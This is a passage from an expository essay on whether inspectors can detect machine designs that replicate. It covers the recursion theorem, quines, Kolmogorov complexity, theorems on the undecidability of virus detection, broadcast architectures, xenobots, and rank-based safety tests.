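An inspector who knew about the method could read w from the row of writing components. But w describes only F, so a test that required a complete self-description would still not find one. Freitas and Merkle add that the scheme may carry a higher risk of evolution, though they do not say why. The reason may be that errors in E are heritable. If a component that should write 0 writes 1, F derives the faulty component from the faulty string, and the offspring gets both errors. Errors on von Neumann's tape are also heritable,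 so the added risk may be small.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

Programs in general can do what Lee and Thatcher's machines do, by a theorem the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. If a program could do something with its own text as an extra input, some program can do the same thing without that input. Jean-Yves Marion, a computer scientist who writes about computer viruses, considers the theorem central to the study of self-reproducing machines.

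Write e(x) for the output of program e on input x, and let g be any program that takes two inputs. The theorem guarantees a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = g(e, x)

The proof takes only a few lines. For any program p, let h(p) be the program that, on input x, runs p on the pair (p, x). Producing h(p) from p is a simple edit to its text. Next, let q be the program that, on the pair (p, x), computes g(h(p), x). Finally, let e be h(q). Then

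e(x) = q(q, x) = g(h(q), x) = g(e, x)

The program e contains q but not a full copy of e. It computes its full text by applying h to q.

If g returns its first input, e prints itself. If g passes its first input to a constructor, e builds a copy of itself. Tarjan (2012) also remarks in *Recursion Theorem* that a machine that produces its own description can be turned into a self-reproducing one.

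*Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo with the same title as Tarjan's, includes this quine in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a string under the name s. The second line uses the string as a template and fills it in with the string itself. It works as follows:

- The template starts with `s = `, which the program prints unchanged.
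- At `%r`, it prints the whole string in quotation marks, just as the string appears in the program.
- At `\n`, it starts a new line.
- It prints the rest of the template, with `%%` coming out as a single percent sign.

The result is the original two lines. The program has 40 characters, including the line break, and the string between the quotation marks has 21. The string describes the second line and the beginning of the first. The program reconstructs the rest of the first line from the string, as F reconstructs the emitter.

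A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare emphasises that a program can obtain its own code even if neither the language nor the operating system lets it look that code up. Stopping programs from reading their own files would therefore block the one-line Unix script that copies itself with `cp`, but not a quine that writes its output to a new file.

### Building steps and shortest descriptions

Storing building steps instead of a picture of the parts, as von Neumann advised, can shorten the description much more. Suppose a machine includes a flat wall of 1,000 by 1,000 girders. A picture that uses four digits for each girder takes four million digits. The steps could be "lay a girder and move right, 1,000 times; go to the start of the next row; do all this 1,000 times". Since 1,000 takes ten binary digits, a suitable code could express these steps in well under 100 digits.

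Taylor calls such a list a recipe. He places the text of an ordinary program between a recipe and a picture of the program's behaviour, because the text contains loops and jumps but usually shows fairly clearly what the program will do. If a recipe is heavily compressed, following it may be the only way to tell what it builds.

*Kolmogorov complexity* measures how far a description can shrink. Fix a universal decoder U, meaning one that can run any program. The complexity of a design D is the length of the shortest program p from which U produces D:

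K(D) = min { |p| : U(p) = D }

Here |p| is the number of binary digits in p. Using another universal decoder changes the value by at most a fixed number of digits, however large the design, because a program can begin with an interpreter for the other decoder.

The wall has low complexity for its size, but most strings hardly compress. There are 2ⁿ strings of n digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits. Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself.

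No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity is more than a million. The second program would contain the text of the first, a loop and the number one million, perhaps 10,000 digits in all. But a string printed by a program of 10,000 digits has a complexity of at most 10,000, which is a contradiction. If the first program were very long, replacing one million with a larger number would give the same contradiction, because writing n takes only about log₂ n digits.

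No test can always tell whether a string p is a description of D under U, which limits any search for compressed descriptions. With such a test, someone could compute K(D) by testing every string in order of length and stopping at the first description of D, but K is not computable. An inspector can still sometimes show that a short string describes a design by decoding it.

The result is of limited help to a designer, because a replicator has to decode its own description. If the replicator can do this in an hour, so can an inspector who knows the string and the decoder. The inspector's difficulty is finding the right string and knowing how long to wait.

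### Searching every substring

Suppose an inspector writes a design D as a string of n digits, chooses a universal decoder U, and asks whether any substring s of D satisfies

U(s) = D

The test clears D if no such substring exists. It seems thorough, since it covers compressed descriptions and recipes and does not require the inspector to know where to look. A string of n digits has n(n + 1)/2 substrings, counting repeats at different positions separately, so a design of a million digits has about 500 billion.

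With no time limit, the inspector can run all the substrings in parallel, one step of each, then a second step of each, and so on. If some substring produces D, the inspector will eventually see it. If none does, some of the runs may continue forever, and the inspector can't always tell an endless run from a slow one. Such a test is *semi-decidable*, because this method confirms every "yes" but not every "no", so it may fail to clear a harmless design.

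A cleverer method can't close this gap. A decoder can require every program to start with one special mark and end with another, with neither mark appearing in between, so that no program contains a smaller one. For any program M, the recursion theorem gives a program D that runs M and, if M halts, prints D. D can refer to the two marks by code numbers, so neither has to appear in its interior. The only substring of D that the decoder can run is D itself, and it produces D exactly when M halts. An algorithm that always answered the inspector's question would therefore decide whether M halts, which Turing proved impossible in general.

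If the inspector allows each substring at most T steps, the test always finishes, after no more than T × n(n + 1)/2 steps. But it misses any description that takes more than T steps to decode. A designer could make the description begin with a countdown from 2⁵⁰. This would delay the machine by only about 13 days at a billion steps a second, because the machine runs only the right substring. An inspector who didn't know which substring to run would have to allow over a million billion steps for each of the 500 billion substrings.

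Laing's machines pass both versions of the test. The decoder just described requires a program to start with a special mark, which a self-inspecting machine doesn't need because it never uses this decoder. Without the mark, every substring fails immediately, so the replicator passes before the time limit is reached.

A different decoder would not help much. In Laing's seven-step machine, the optional string C can be anything. Suppose C has m digits and the other parts stay fixed. Each choice of C gives a different machine, which needs its own description. By the same count as before, fewer than one in 1,024 of these machines has a description shorter than m − 10 digits, so in nearly all of them the inspector will find no short substring that decodes to the whole machine. With a decoder that just copies its input, the test would not clear any machine.

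### No algorithm decides replication

The problem with the substring test remains if we ask directly whether a design can replicate, instead of asking the narrower question about descriptions. Let D(M) be a replicator that contains a computer, such as von Neumann's machine, with its controller changed to first run a program M in a sealed part of its memory. If M halts, the machine copies itself, including M in its original form.

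If M halts, D(M) makes a copy, which runs M, finds that it halts and makes another. If M never halts, D(M) never starts to copy. So

D(M) can replicate if and only if M halts.

A fixed procedure constructs D(M) from M, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given design can replicate could also decide whether any given program halts. Since that is impossible, no algorithm can decide for every design whether it can replicate.

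The proof assumes a universal system, in which the machine can run any program and add memory without limit. It also assumes an environment that does not copy designs by itself. Under the parity rule, where every pattern replicates, the answer is always "yes", so no algorithm is needed.

It follows that every computable sound test rejects infinitely many harmless designs. Suppose a computable sound test rejected only finitely many harmless designs. We could then decide whether any design can replicate by running the test and checking rejected designs against a list of the harmless ones. A design that the test clears cannot replicate, because the test is sound. A rejected design is harmless if it is on the list and can replicate if it is not. But replication is undecidable, so no such finite list can exist.

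A test that sometimes runs forever instead of refusing does no better. For any M, we could run M and apply the test to D(M) at the same time. If M halts, we see it halt. If M never halts, the test eventually clears D(M), apart from a finite list of exceptions we could look up. We could therefore decide halting again.

Useful sound tests are still possible. Suppose M is written in a language in which a program can stop only by executing the halt instruction. A test could clear D(M) whenever M does not contain that instruction. It would read M once, never clear a replicator among these designs, and clear infinitely many harmless ones. It would wrongly refuse D(M) when M contains the instruction but never reaches it. The inspector could then add rules for programs whose first instruction jumps to itself and for other kinds of endless loop. Each improved test could remain sound, but it would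 still be incomplete.

Some sound tests do not need to analyse M. If the whole design has no way to make or obtain one of its essential parts, it cannot replicate, regardless of what M does.

### Theorems about computer viruses

Fred Cohen used a similar argument about computer viruses in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), which he later included in *Computer Viruses* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an evolved one. This is narrower than replication, since a program that only makes separate copies of itself infects no other program.

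Suppose someone claims to have a procedure A that correctly classifies every program as a virus or harmless. Cohen's counterexample is a program that applies A to itself. It infects other programs if A classifies it as harmless and infects nothing if A classifies it as a virus, so A is wrong in both cases.

For a sound test of replication, the same construction gives a definite result. Let T be a sound test that always gives an answer, and consider this program p:

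If T clears p, replicate. Otherwise, stop.

The recursion theorem guarantees that p can refer to its own text. T cannot clear p, because p would then replicate and T would not be sound. So T refuses p, and p stops without making a copy. We can produce as many of these harmless but refused designs as we like by adding different comments to p, without first supposing that T refuses only finitely many. These false alarms are not especially worrying, however, since p contains all the machinery of a replicator and an engineer would rarely need to build it.

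Cohen suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms on harmless programs in order to catch a large number of viruses. This may be reasonable for ordinary antivirus software, but a sound test can accept only the false alarms.

He also argued that watching what a program does would not solve the problem. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, can compile a new version of itself, and by his definition it is then a virus. Whether it does so depends on its input, so predicting its behaviour requires recognising the inputs that trigger it. This objection applies to predicting replication from ordinary use. Someone who stops a machine when it begins to copy itself doesn't need to predict this, but must be watching when it happens.

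Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, proved a different result. They defined a virus as a set of programs in which each program eventually produces all the others, and to which no other program can be added. The definition covers viruses that change form between copies. It also covers programs that copy themselves without infecting others, so it is closer to the definition of a replicator.

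One of their example viruses, W, contains a replaceable routine that each copy applies to its own text. If the routine returns "true", the virus stops. Otherwise, it puts a random routine into a new copy and spreads. In the first version, the routine always returns "false", so the virus can start spreading.

Any detector for W gets at least one program wrong. The new routine in a copy of W can be any program, including the detector itself. If the detector flags the program that contains it, that program stops without spreading, so it is not an instance of W and the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector does not flag the program, the program spreads, and the detector has missed an instance. Chess and White also describe a version that needs no random numbers, because its copies work through all possible routines in order.

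The two theorems differ in the order of their quantifiers, where A stands for a detector and V for a virus:

- Cohen: ∀A ∃V, or for every detector there is some virus that it does not detect correctly.
- Chess and White: ∃V ∀A, or there is one virus that no detector detects correctly.

Cohen had claimed that for any particular virus, some particular scheme can detect it. In his example, every infected file starts with the line 1234567, so a program only has to look for that line. W is a counterexample if detection has to be free of errors, but the claim holds for W if false alarms are acceptable. The text around W's replaceable routine is the same in every copy, so a program that searches for this text will find every instance of W, along with some programs that never spread. Chess and White likewise saw no reason to think that W would escape detection in practice.

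Similar limits apply to descriptions that a program unpacks as it runs. A review of malware analysis by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists two tasks as undecidable: detecting viruses, and detecting whether a program unpacks and runs hidden code. The second task resembles searching for a compressed description, and it too concerns a detector that must always be right.

### Bounded designs, environments and times

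Spinellis (2003) argued that reliably detecting viruses can be very hard even when their length is bounded. He reduced *satisfiability* to this detection problem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. No known method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

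His virus carries a formula, a counter that starts at 0, and a flag that starts as "false". In each generation, the virus reads the binary digits of the counter as the values of the formula's variables. It changes the flag to "true" if these values satisfy the formula, and adds one to the counter. The flag never changes back. For the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the generations are:

| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Value of the formula | Flag afterwards |
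|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | True | False | False | False |
| 2 | False | True | True | True |
| 3 | True | True | False | True |

After four generations, the counter is at 4 and the flag is "true". Suppose a detector must decide whether a program with the same formula, the counter at 4 and the flag at "true" is a later form of the original virus. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when some values satisfy the formula. A detector that was always right and ran in polynomial time would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time.

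Spinellis concludes that reliable detection of bounded-length viruses is NP-complete. His reduction supports only the claim that detection is at least as hard as satisfiability. NP-completeness also requires a quick way to check every "yes" answer, given a suitable hint, and he does not prove that one exists for bounded-length viruses in general. The problem for his virus is still decidable, unlike Cohen's, because a detector can try all 2ᴺ combinations of values for N variables. That is 64 combinations for six variables, but about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

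He also points out that a detector could flag every program with the virus's replication rule, whatever its counter and flag. It would run in linear time and catch every form of the virus, but it would raise some false alarms. Detection is hard here, and undecidable in the other theorems, because the detector is required to miss no viruses and raise no false alarms.

An inspector can check whether a design replicates by simulating it and looking for copies, provided that the design and its environment fit into a closed grid of N cells, the inspector knows every cell's starting state and the rule that updates the cells, and the question covers only T steps. Because the supplies in the grid are limited, the question also has to specify how many generations count as replication. The simulation needs about N × T cell updates, plus the work of looking for copies. An ordinary computer can manage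 the ten billion updates needed for 10,000 cells and a million steps.

D(M) is no longer an obstacle, because the simulation shows whether M halts within the time limit. Even without a limit, whether M halts is decidable in a closed, deterministic grid. A grid of N cells with k states each has only kᴺ possible arrangements, so it must eventually repeat one and then cycle forever. Waiting for a repeat may take far too long to be useful, since even a hundred two-state cells have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ arrangements.

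Replication is harder to decide when the inspector does not know exactly how the environment starts. Consider a machine that reads N digits from its surroundings, treats them as values for the variables of a formula, and copies itself only if they satisfy the formula. Some surroundings let it replicate exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If T is not too large, simulating the right surroundings quickly confirms a "yes", so this bounded problem is NP-complete. An inspector can avoid the search by refusing every machine with this kind of copying mechanism, but it will then also refuse machines that can never replicate because their formulas are unsatisfiable.

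If decoding takes too long, the substring test stops and clears the design without restriction. A time limit on replication is different because the simulation covers only the first T steps. If a machine waits T + 1 steps before copying itself, the inspector can correctly clear it for the first T steps, provided that someone then switches it off. Someone must also enforce the limit on the environment, because a larger grid might supply more memory, more parts or a description.

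## Descriptions held in the environment

A design that cannot replicate in one environment may replicate in another that supplies more. The robot that only has to insert a fuse is an extreme case. In the *Theoretical Background* version, it stands beside a conveyor belt of fuses in a long row of identical industrial robots, all complete except for a fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from the belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which can then do the same for the next robot.

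An inspector who took the robot apart would find a short program for picking up fuses and plugging them in. The program contains nothing about motors or joints, because the unfinished robots already have them.

### From finished robots to raw material

The NASA team suggested measuring the complexity of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. They saw replication as a continuum, with the fuse robot at one extreme. At the other, they imagined a machine that could copy itself out of a plasma containing equal amounts of every isotope, where the surroundings supply energy and matter but no useful order. Nobody has yet divided this continuum into agreed stages, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* treats a hierarchy of conditions for non-trivial replication as an open problem.

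Kolmogorov complexity has a conditional version that takes account of the environment:

K(D | E) = min { |p| : U(p, E) = D }

K(D | E) is the length of the shortest program p from which the decoder U produces the design D when U can also consult a complete description of the environment E. Information about D that is not in E has to come from the design, so K(D | E) is roughly the least information the design must carry.

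Suppose a machine consists of 1,000 parts in a row. There are 16 types of part, so it takes four binary digits to specify a part's type.

| What the environment supplies | What is left to specify | Binary digits |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that lack only a fuse, which fits one of 16 sockets | The socket | 4 |
| Finished modules of eight kinds, of which the machine needs four | Four modules in order, at three digits each | 12 |
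| Loose parts of all 16 types | 1,000 parts in order, at four digits each | 4,000 |
| Raw material, with 2,000 digits needed to shape each type of part | The order of the parts and the 16 shapes | 36,000 |

The machine is the same in every row, but the amount left to specify differs by a factor of 9,000. These figures are the lengths of particular descriptions, so the true values of K(D | E) may be lower. They also leave out the program that interprets the digits.

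The NASA estimates follow the same pattern. In von Neumann's cellular model, every cell is already in place and only needs signals to set its state, so describing a machine of 100,000 cells takes about a million digits. Describing a lunar factory that starts from raw soil might take up to 10¹² digits. The team also compared the 10²⁸ digits needed to describe a human body atom by atom with the 10¹⁰ in a set of human chromosomes, and concluded that the Earth's ordered environment must make up the difference. The environment explains only part of it, because a child doesn't have to match its parents atom for atom, so most of the 10²⁸ digits don't need to be specified.

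A design with a low K(D | E) is not necessarily a replicator. In a yard full of bricks, specifying another brick takes very little information, but bricks do not copy themselves. A high value does not imply a separate description either. The machine in the third row could carry its 4,000 digits in the order of its own parts, where a self-inspecting machine would find them.

The measure can also overstate how much of the description the environment holds. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, points out that a short program might search through all possible machines and output the first one that replicates under the environment's laws. K(D | E) would then be small even for von Neumann's machine in an empty grid, although nothing in the grid carries out the search. Such a program may not exist, because no finite simulation can confirm that a machine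 will go on replicating forever. Still, an inspector should count only information that something in the environment can deliver.

In another of Doubrovinski's examples, the environment holds a password w of L binary digits. Each object consists of a tape and a machine, and the machine is also a string of L binary digits. If the machine equals w, the environment produces two offspring with the same tape and machine. Otherwise, it produces none. With L = 20, only one machine in 1,048,576 can replicate. The environment contains all 20 digits, so K(w | E) is close to zero, although someone who looked only at the success rate might credit the machine with 20 digits of replicating machinery. If someone changes the password, this machine can no longer replicate and another can, although neither machine has changed.

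Doubrovinski says that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI system from Anthropic, wrote the definitions and proofs in this part of the preprint. The proof for the password example is only a few lines long, so readers can check it.

### Broadcast instructions

In a broadcast architecture, the environment supplies the instructions: a transmitter sends building steps to machines that have receivers and tools. According to Freitas and Merkle, this virtually rules out replication outside "a very controlled and highly artificial setting". The safety case has three parts:

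- A machine that escapes loses the signal and can no longer build.
- Switching off the transmitter stops every machine at once, including any that the operator has lost track of.
- Damage to a machine does not change the transmitted design, so its offspring do not inherit the damage.

Jacobstein calls such designs with encrypted instructions "inherently safe", but explains that he means safer than systems without several layers of built-in controls.

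The case is strong as long as the transmitter is the machine's only source of information about how to build itself, but self-inspection could provide another. A broadcast machine already has a constructor that can build the whole machine from instructions. If it also has a sensor that identifies parts, perhaps for checking its own work, it is close to the variant of Laing's machine that acts on each reading immediately. It lacks only a rule for passing the readings to the constructor.

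Such a rule could be short. If the full building steps take ten million digits and the rule takes 500, a machine with no room for the steps might easily have room for the rule. If an engineer transmitted the rule once as part of a repair program, the machine would no longer need the transmitter. Encryption would not prevent this, because the message would come from someone with the key. The physical limits on self-inspection still apply, so the risk is greatest for machines made of labelled modules or exposed chains.

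A signal may also last longer than its sender intended, because receivers often store part of a message while they process it. If each machine can store 1,000 digits, no single machine can keep a ten-million-digit blueprint, but 10,000 machines could keep 1,000 digits each and read them out to one another in turn. An inspector who found no blueprint in any machine before the broadcast would then find one ten-thousandth of it in each.

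A message can persist without anyone storing it. If two relay stations 1,500 kilometres apart pass a radio message back and forth at a billion digits a second, the round trip takes a hundredth of a second, so about ten million digits are in flight at any time. The whole blueprint would keep travelling between the relays after the original transmitter was switched off.

The transmitted instructions might also explain how to build another transmitter. Neither the transmitter nor the machine could then replicate alone, but the two could replicate together. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* (2018) has a definition that covers this case, because it applies to sets of machines. Let G(M₀, R₀) be the set of machines that the set M₀ produces from the resources R₀. Then M₀ is self-replicating if there is some R₀ for which

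G(M₀, R₀) = M₀

This definition depends on whether any resources would make replication possible. An inspector has to consider the resources the machines will actually have, and examine the transmitter and receivers together.

### Viruses and parasites

A virus carries instructions but relies on its environment for the builder. A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It inserts its DNA into a bacterium, whose machinery copies the DNA and makes the parts of new viruses. The NASA team suggested that the length of the inserted DNA is a fair measure of the virus's contribution. For the small phage ΦX174, this length is 5,386 bases, or 10,772 binary digits at two per base. The genome of its host, *E. coli*, is roughly 850 times as long, with about 4.6 million bases, or 9.2 million binary digits.

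The Foresight guidelines count a device as an autonomous replicator only if it contains both a builder and instructions. A virus contains only the instructions, so an inspector who used this definition as a safety check would clear every virus. The blueprint-presence test would flag them, provided the inspector accepted the bacterium as the decoder.

Jacobstein describes natural viruses as fast-evolving and easy to hijack for harmful purposes. A virus can spread even though it is not an autonomous replicator.

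Freitas and Merkle's map of replicator designs avoids this mistake. It first classifies systems by whether they can copy themselves and whether they can make anything else. Viruses are "nonproductive replicators", which make only copies of themselves. The source of the information is a separate property, one of 137 on the map, so a system that depends on outside help can still be a replicator.

Tierra has parasites that depend on other programs much as viruses depend on cells. The best-known has 45 instructions, compared with the ancestor's 80. There are 32 possible instructions, so each takes five bits, and the parasite needs 225 bits compared with the ancestor's 400. The parasite can measure itself and reserve memory for its offspring, but it has no copying routine, so it searches nearby memory for another program's routine and runs that.

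A single mutation in the ancestor can produce this parasite by making a marker in the middle of the program match the marker at the end. The ancestor then measures and copies only its first 45 instructions. The shortened program can replicate next to an intact ancestor, but not in an otherwise empty memory. Under the two-part Foresight definition, it is not an autonomous replicator in either place, because it does not contain the copying machinery.

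Inspectors may soon have to judge such designs that no human wrote. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in a preprint that AI models trained on genomes had generated complete phage genomes. Of the roughly 300 they tested, 16 produced working viruses. Each of these viruses needs a bacterium to build it, so none is an autonomous replicator by the Foresight definition. A test that examined the genomes but not their possible hosts would leave out what builds the viruses.

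### Cell clusters that gather loose cells

The environment can also do most of the assembly. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) studied xenobots, each a ball of about 3,000 cells taken from a frog embryo. The cells on the surface grow cilia, tiny beating hairs that make the ball swim.

The researchers put 12 balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells. As the balls swam, they pushed loose cells into piles. The cells in a pile stuck together, and a pile of at least 50 could develop over five days into a new swimming ball. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells, where they could build piles of their own.

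In four of the five trials, the balls produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation until they were too small to swim. If a replicator's copies must be able to make further copies, only the fifth trial qualifies, and only for one generation.

The parents were still necessary. When the researchers left loose cells in a dish without them, no offspring formed at any of the densities tested. The parents pushed the loose cells together, and the cells then stuck to each other and grew cilia on their own.

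Kriegman and colleagues found no distinct parts that correspond to von Neumann's constructor, copier, controller or blueprint. An inspector would find a frog genome in every cell, but the parents do not pass theirs on, because the loose cells that form the offspring already have their own. Reading the genome also would not reveal whether a cluster can replicate this way, since the cells are genetically unmodified.

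The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better shape for the parents. The algorithm started with 16 random shapes and simulated a group of nine parents for each. It scored a shape by

f = g + s/p

where g is the number of generations, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size that a pile needs to become an offspring. With p = 108, a group that managed two generations and left a largest final pile of 54 would score 2.5. The algorithm copied and altered the shapes, kept the more successful ones and repeated the process.

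The best shape the team could make was a C with a narrow mouth that collects loose cells. In three trials, C-shaped parents achieved two, three and four generations, and a fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. The average was 3, compared with 1.2 for balls, although there were only eight trials in all.

The C-shaped parents produced balls, so the chosen shape was not inherited and the C-shape is not a replicator in the strict sense. It gave a line of balls a better start by making the first offspring larger. Across the eight trials, larger first offspring went with more generations (rank correlation 0.93).

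In further simulations, the algorithm also improved replication by changing the environment. When it added walls to the floor of the dish, ordinary balls replicated for more generations than on a flat floor. In a cluttered dish, where simulated balls could not replicate at all, it found other shapes that could. None of this required a stored description. An optimiser that rewards replication can thus find designs that a blueprint-presence test would clear, even if nobody is trying to evade the test.

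### Classifications and measures that include the environment

Webster and Malcolm, in *Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances*, classify reproducers by how much they rely on outside agents. They use the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something the environment makes possible for an agent, such as sitting on a chair. They distinguish four main types and further divide reproducers into active, passive and "biactive".

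A rougher division is enough for comparing the cases here. It depends only on where the instructions and the builder are:

| | Builder in the design | Builder in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions in the design** | Von Neumann's machine | A virus or a Tierra parasite |
| **Instructions in the environment** | A broadcast machine | A cell in a grid whose rule switches on the neighbours of any cell that is on |

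Only von Neumann's machine meets the Foresight definition, but everything in the table can replicate in a suitable environment. Self-inspecting machines have a builder but do not clearly belong in either row.

In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, Adams and Lipson (2009) replace such categories with a number. They treat self-replication as a matter of degree and a property of a system's interaction with its surroundings. In their example, a snowshoe hare is a good replicator in a northern forest, a poor one in a desert and a hopeless one in deep space.

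Their measure compares two environments that are as similar as possible, except that E₁ contains the system S at the start and E₂ does not. Let P₁(t) and P₂(t) be the shares of each environment that match S closely enough at time t. The score is

R = log ( Σ P₁(t) / Σ P₂(t) )

where the sums run over all times up to some limit, which then goes to infinity. A positive score means that adding S leads to more of S in the future, and a negative score means that it leads to less. In one example, a pattern on a ring of seven cells appears 13 times in 14 steps in one environment and seven times in the other, which gives log(13/7), or about 0.62. The result depends on how the comparison is set up. Adams and Lipson note that if they had removed the pattern by changing a different cell, the score would have been zero.

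The measure does not depend on who does the work, so a person who replaces parts as a robot uses them counts the same as a large store of parts. This suits a safety check, since the robots multiply in either case. The xenobots' dependence on researchers for fresh cells is therefore no reason to ignore them, as long as someone will keep supplying the cells.

The score itself would be a poor safety test, however. Suppose someone puts a brick in a room where bricks never form. The brick is present at every later time in one environment and never in the other. Adams and Lipson assign an infinite score to systems that can exist in an environment only if someone puts them there, so the brick gets an infinite score without making any copies. (Their formal definition seems to leave such cases undefined.)

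The fuse robot shows the opposite error. Suppose that if nobody puts a working robot in the row, a technician will insert a fuse in one of the robots a minute later. Every robot in a finite row will eventually work in either case, so the ratio approaches 1 and the score approaches zero, even though the robots replicate. The measure reflects how much difference one early copy makes, but an inspector needs to know whether copies lead to further copies.

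Comparing what happens with and without the system is still useful, as the xenobot control experiment shows, but watching without interfering can be less informative. Doubrovinski describes two environments that produce offspring from an object with a tape and a machine. One rebuilds the machine from the tape, and the other copies the parent's machine directly. If the parent's machine matches its tape, the two histories are identical. If someone alters the machine but not the tape, offspring in the first environment have the original machine, while those in the second have the altered one. So an inspector who only watches undisturbed copying cannot tell whether a replicator's tape plays any part in it.

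### What the inspector has to specify

Since a verdict holds only for a stated environment, the inspector has to say what that environment contains. The examples indicate what the specification has to cover:

- **Supplies.** It must list the available parts and energy, how nearly finished the parts are, and whether anyone will replace them.
- **Information.** It must include signals and recordings, even those that may remain after the transmitter is off.
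- **Builders and readers.** These include host cells, copying routines, automatic factories and other copies of the design.
- **Laws.** These include a cellular automaton's update rule.
- **Obstacles.** Clutter, stop signals and anything else that prevents copying matter only as long as they remain.
- **Time.** The inspector must know how long these conditions will last.

Inspectors might try to save work by testing a design only in the richest environment it is likely to meet. If nothing in that environment hinders copying, a design that cannot replicate there cannot replicate anywhere with fewer supplies. The test can mislead if something does hinder copying, as when the simulated balls could not replicate in a cluttered dish but could in a clear one.

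An inspector cannot clear a design for every possible environment. For any machine, there is a version of Doubrovinski's environment whose password is that machine, and the machine replicates there. Any machine also replicates in a factory that duplicates whatever someone puts into it. The inspector therefore has to choose a limited class of environments and clear a design only if it cannot replicate in any of them. The class has to exclude the duplicating factory, because otherwise the inspector could clear nothing. But if it includes only an empty warehouse, the inspector can clear almost every design, and the verdict is of little use to anyone who plans to take the machine elsewhere.

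## Tests that ask what a design can build

Every replicator needs something to assemble the copy and a source of parts, wherever it gets its information. An inspector who has chosen a class of environments can therefore ignore the description and examine the builders and supplies. Such tests can be sound, but they too reject some harmless designs. Every computable sound test must do so if designs may contain a general-purpose computer.

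### Ranking the machines

In common experience, machines make things simpler than themselves, which suggests a test. The inspector lists the design, the machines in its environment, and every machine that any listed machine could help to build, then gives each type of machine a whole number, its rank. A ranking is valid if each product ranks lower than the highest-ranked machine that helps to build it. The test clears a design if, in some valid ranking, no machine present at the start ranks higher than the design.

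To see that this is sound, let m be the highest rank present at the start, and suppose the machines eventually build a first product of rank m or more. Each of its helpers either was there at the start, and so ranks at most m, or was built earlier, and so ranks below m. The product must rank lower than its highest-ranked helper, so it ranks below m, which is a contradiction. The machines therefore never build one of rank m or more, and a design with the highest starting rank is never copied. The proof assumes that every product has a builder. A machine that can form by itself from loose parts cannot be included in a valid ranking.

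Suppose a workshop contains four types of machine:

| Machine | Rank | What helps to build it | Highest rank among the helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 4 | Nothing in the workshop can build it | None |
| Arm | 3 | Factory and lathe | 4 |
| Lathe | 2 | Arm and drill | 3 |
| Drill | 1 | Lathe | 2 |

The ranking is valid, so the workshop will never have a second factory, though it will have more of everything else. If it starts with one of each, and each factory makes one arm a day, each arm one lathe and each lathe one drill, then after 20 days there are 21 arms, 211 lathes and 1,351 drills. A single machine whose numbers doubled every day would have reached 1,048,576. A valid ranking prevents exponential growth, provided that each machine can take the lead in only a limited number of jobs a day. The number of machines in the second rank from the top then grows at most in proportion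 to the time, the number in the third at most in proportion to its square, and so on.

The test clears the factory but not the lathe. In a workshop with a factory and a drill but no lathe or arm, adding a single lathe would let the factory make arms, and the arms would make more lathes. The lathe would replicate as a virus does, with the help of a more capable host. To clear a design that is not at the top, the inspector needs a stricter rule, under which each product ranks lower than *every* machine that helps build it. Rank then falls at each step of descent, so no machine can have a descendant of its own type. The lathe fails this rule however the machines are ranked, because lathes help build arms and arms help build lathes.

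Suppose the inspector has overlooked a repair robot that can build a second factory with the help of an arm. The proof fails when it compares the helpers' ranks, because the robot has no rank. Adding the robot to the list at rank 5 makes the ranking valid again, but the robot is then at the top and the proof no longer applies to the factory. If the factory can also build repair robots, no valid ranking exists, because every machine on the list then has a builder and the top one would need a builder that outranked it.

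A ranking is thus a proof about a model of the workshop, and is only as reliable as that model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose the same approach for AI systems. A verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification relative to a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. For the workshop, the world model is the list of machines and what they can build, and the specification is that no second factory appears.

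The rule also covers machines that replicate only as a group. If P builds Q and Q builds P, neither copies itself directly, but P would have to rank both above and below Q. Friedman, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, complains that much of the literature assumes a replicator must be a single complex machine. He points out that all the factories in the United States together, with human help, can clearly produce more of their own kind. An inspector may also want to know the smallest part of such a group that could rebuild the rest. *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View* solves this problem for finite self-replicating systems.

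Friedman's example means that no valid ranking covers an industrial economy, so the full test could not clear even a spoon there. Under the stricter rule, the inspector only has to rank the machines that the design helps to build, the machines that those help to build, and so on. A spoon then passes, as long as the inspector doesn't count feeding the people who make spoons as helping to build spoons.

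Other harmless designs still fail. One example is a robot that can copy itself only with a discontinued type of motor, when only one spare is left in the world. It can make one copy, but that copy can't make another, so the robot is not a replicator. It fails the test anyway because its type would have to rank below itself. The inspector also has to list every job a machine might do, and a general-purpose constructor might do almost anything. With a cautious list, a constructor will therefore fail even if its program only ever makes spoons.

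Laing's machines fail the test for the same reason as the robot with the spare motor, but in their case this is the correct result. The parent helps to build a machine of its own type, so that type's number would have to be lower than itself, which is impossible. This is true whether or not the parent writes out a description along the way.

### Generation theory

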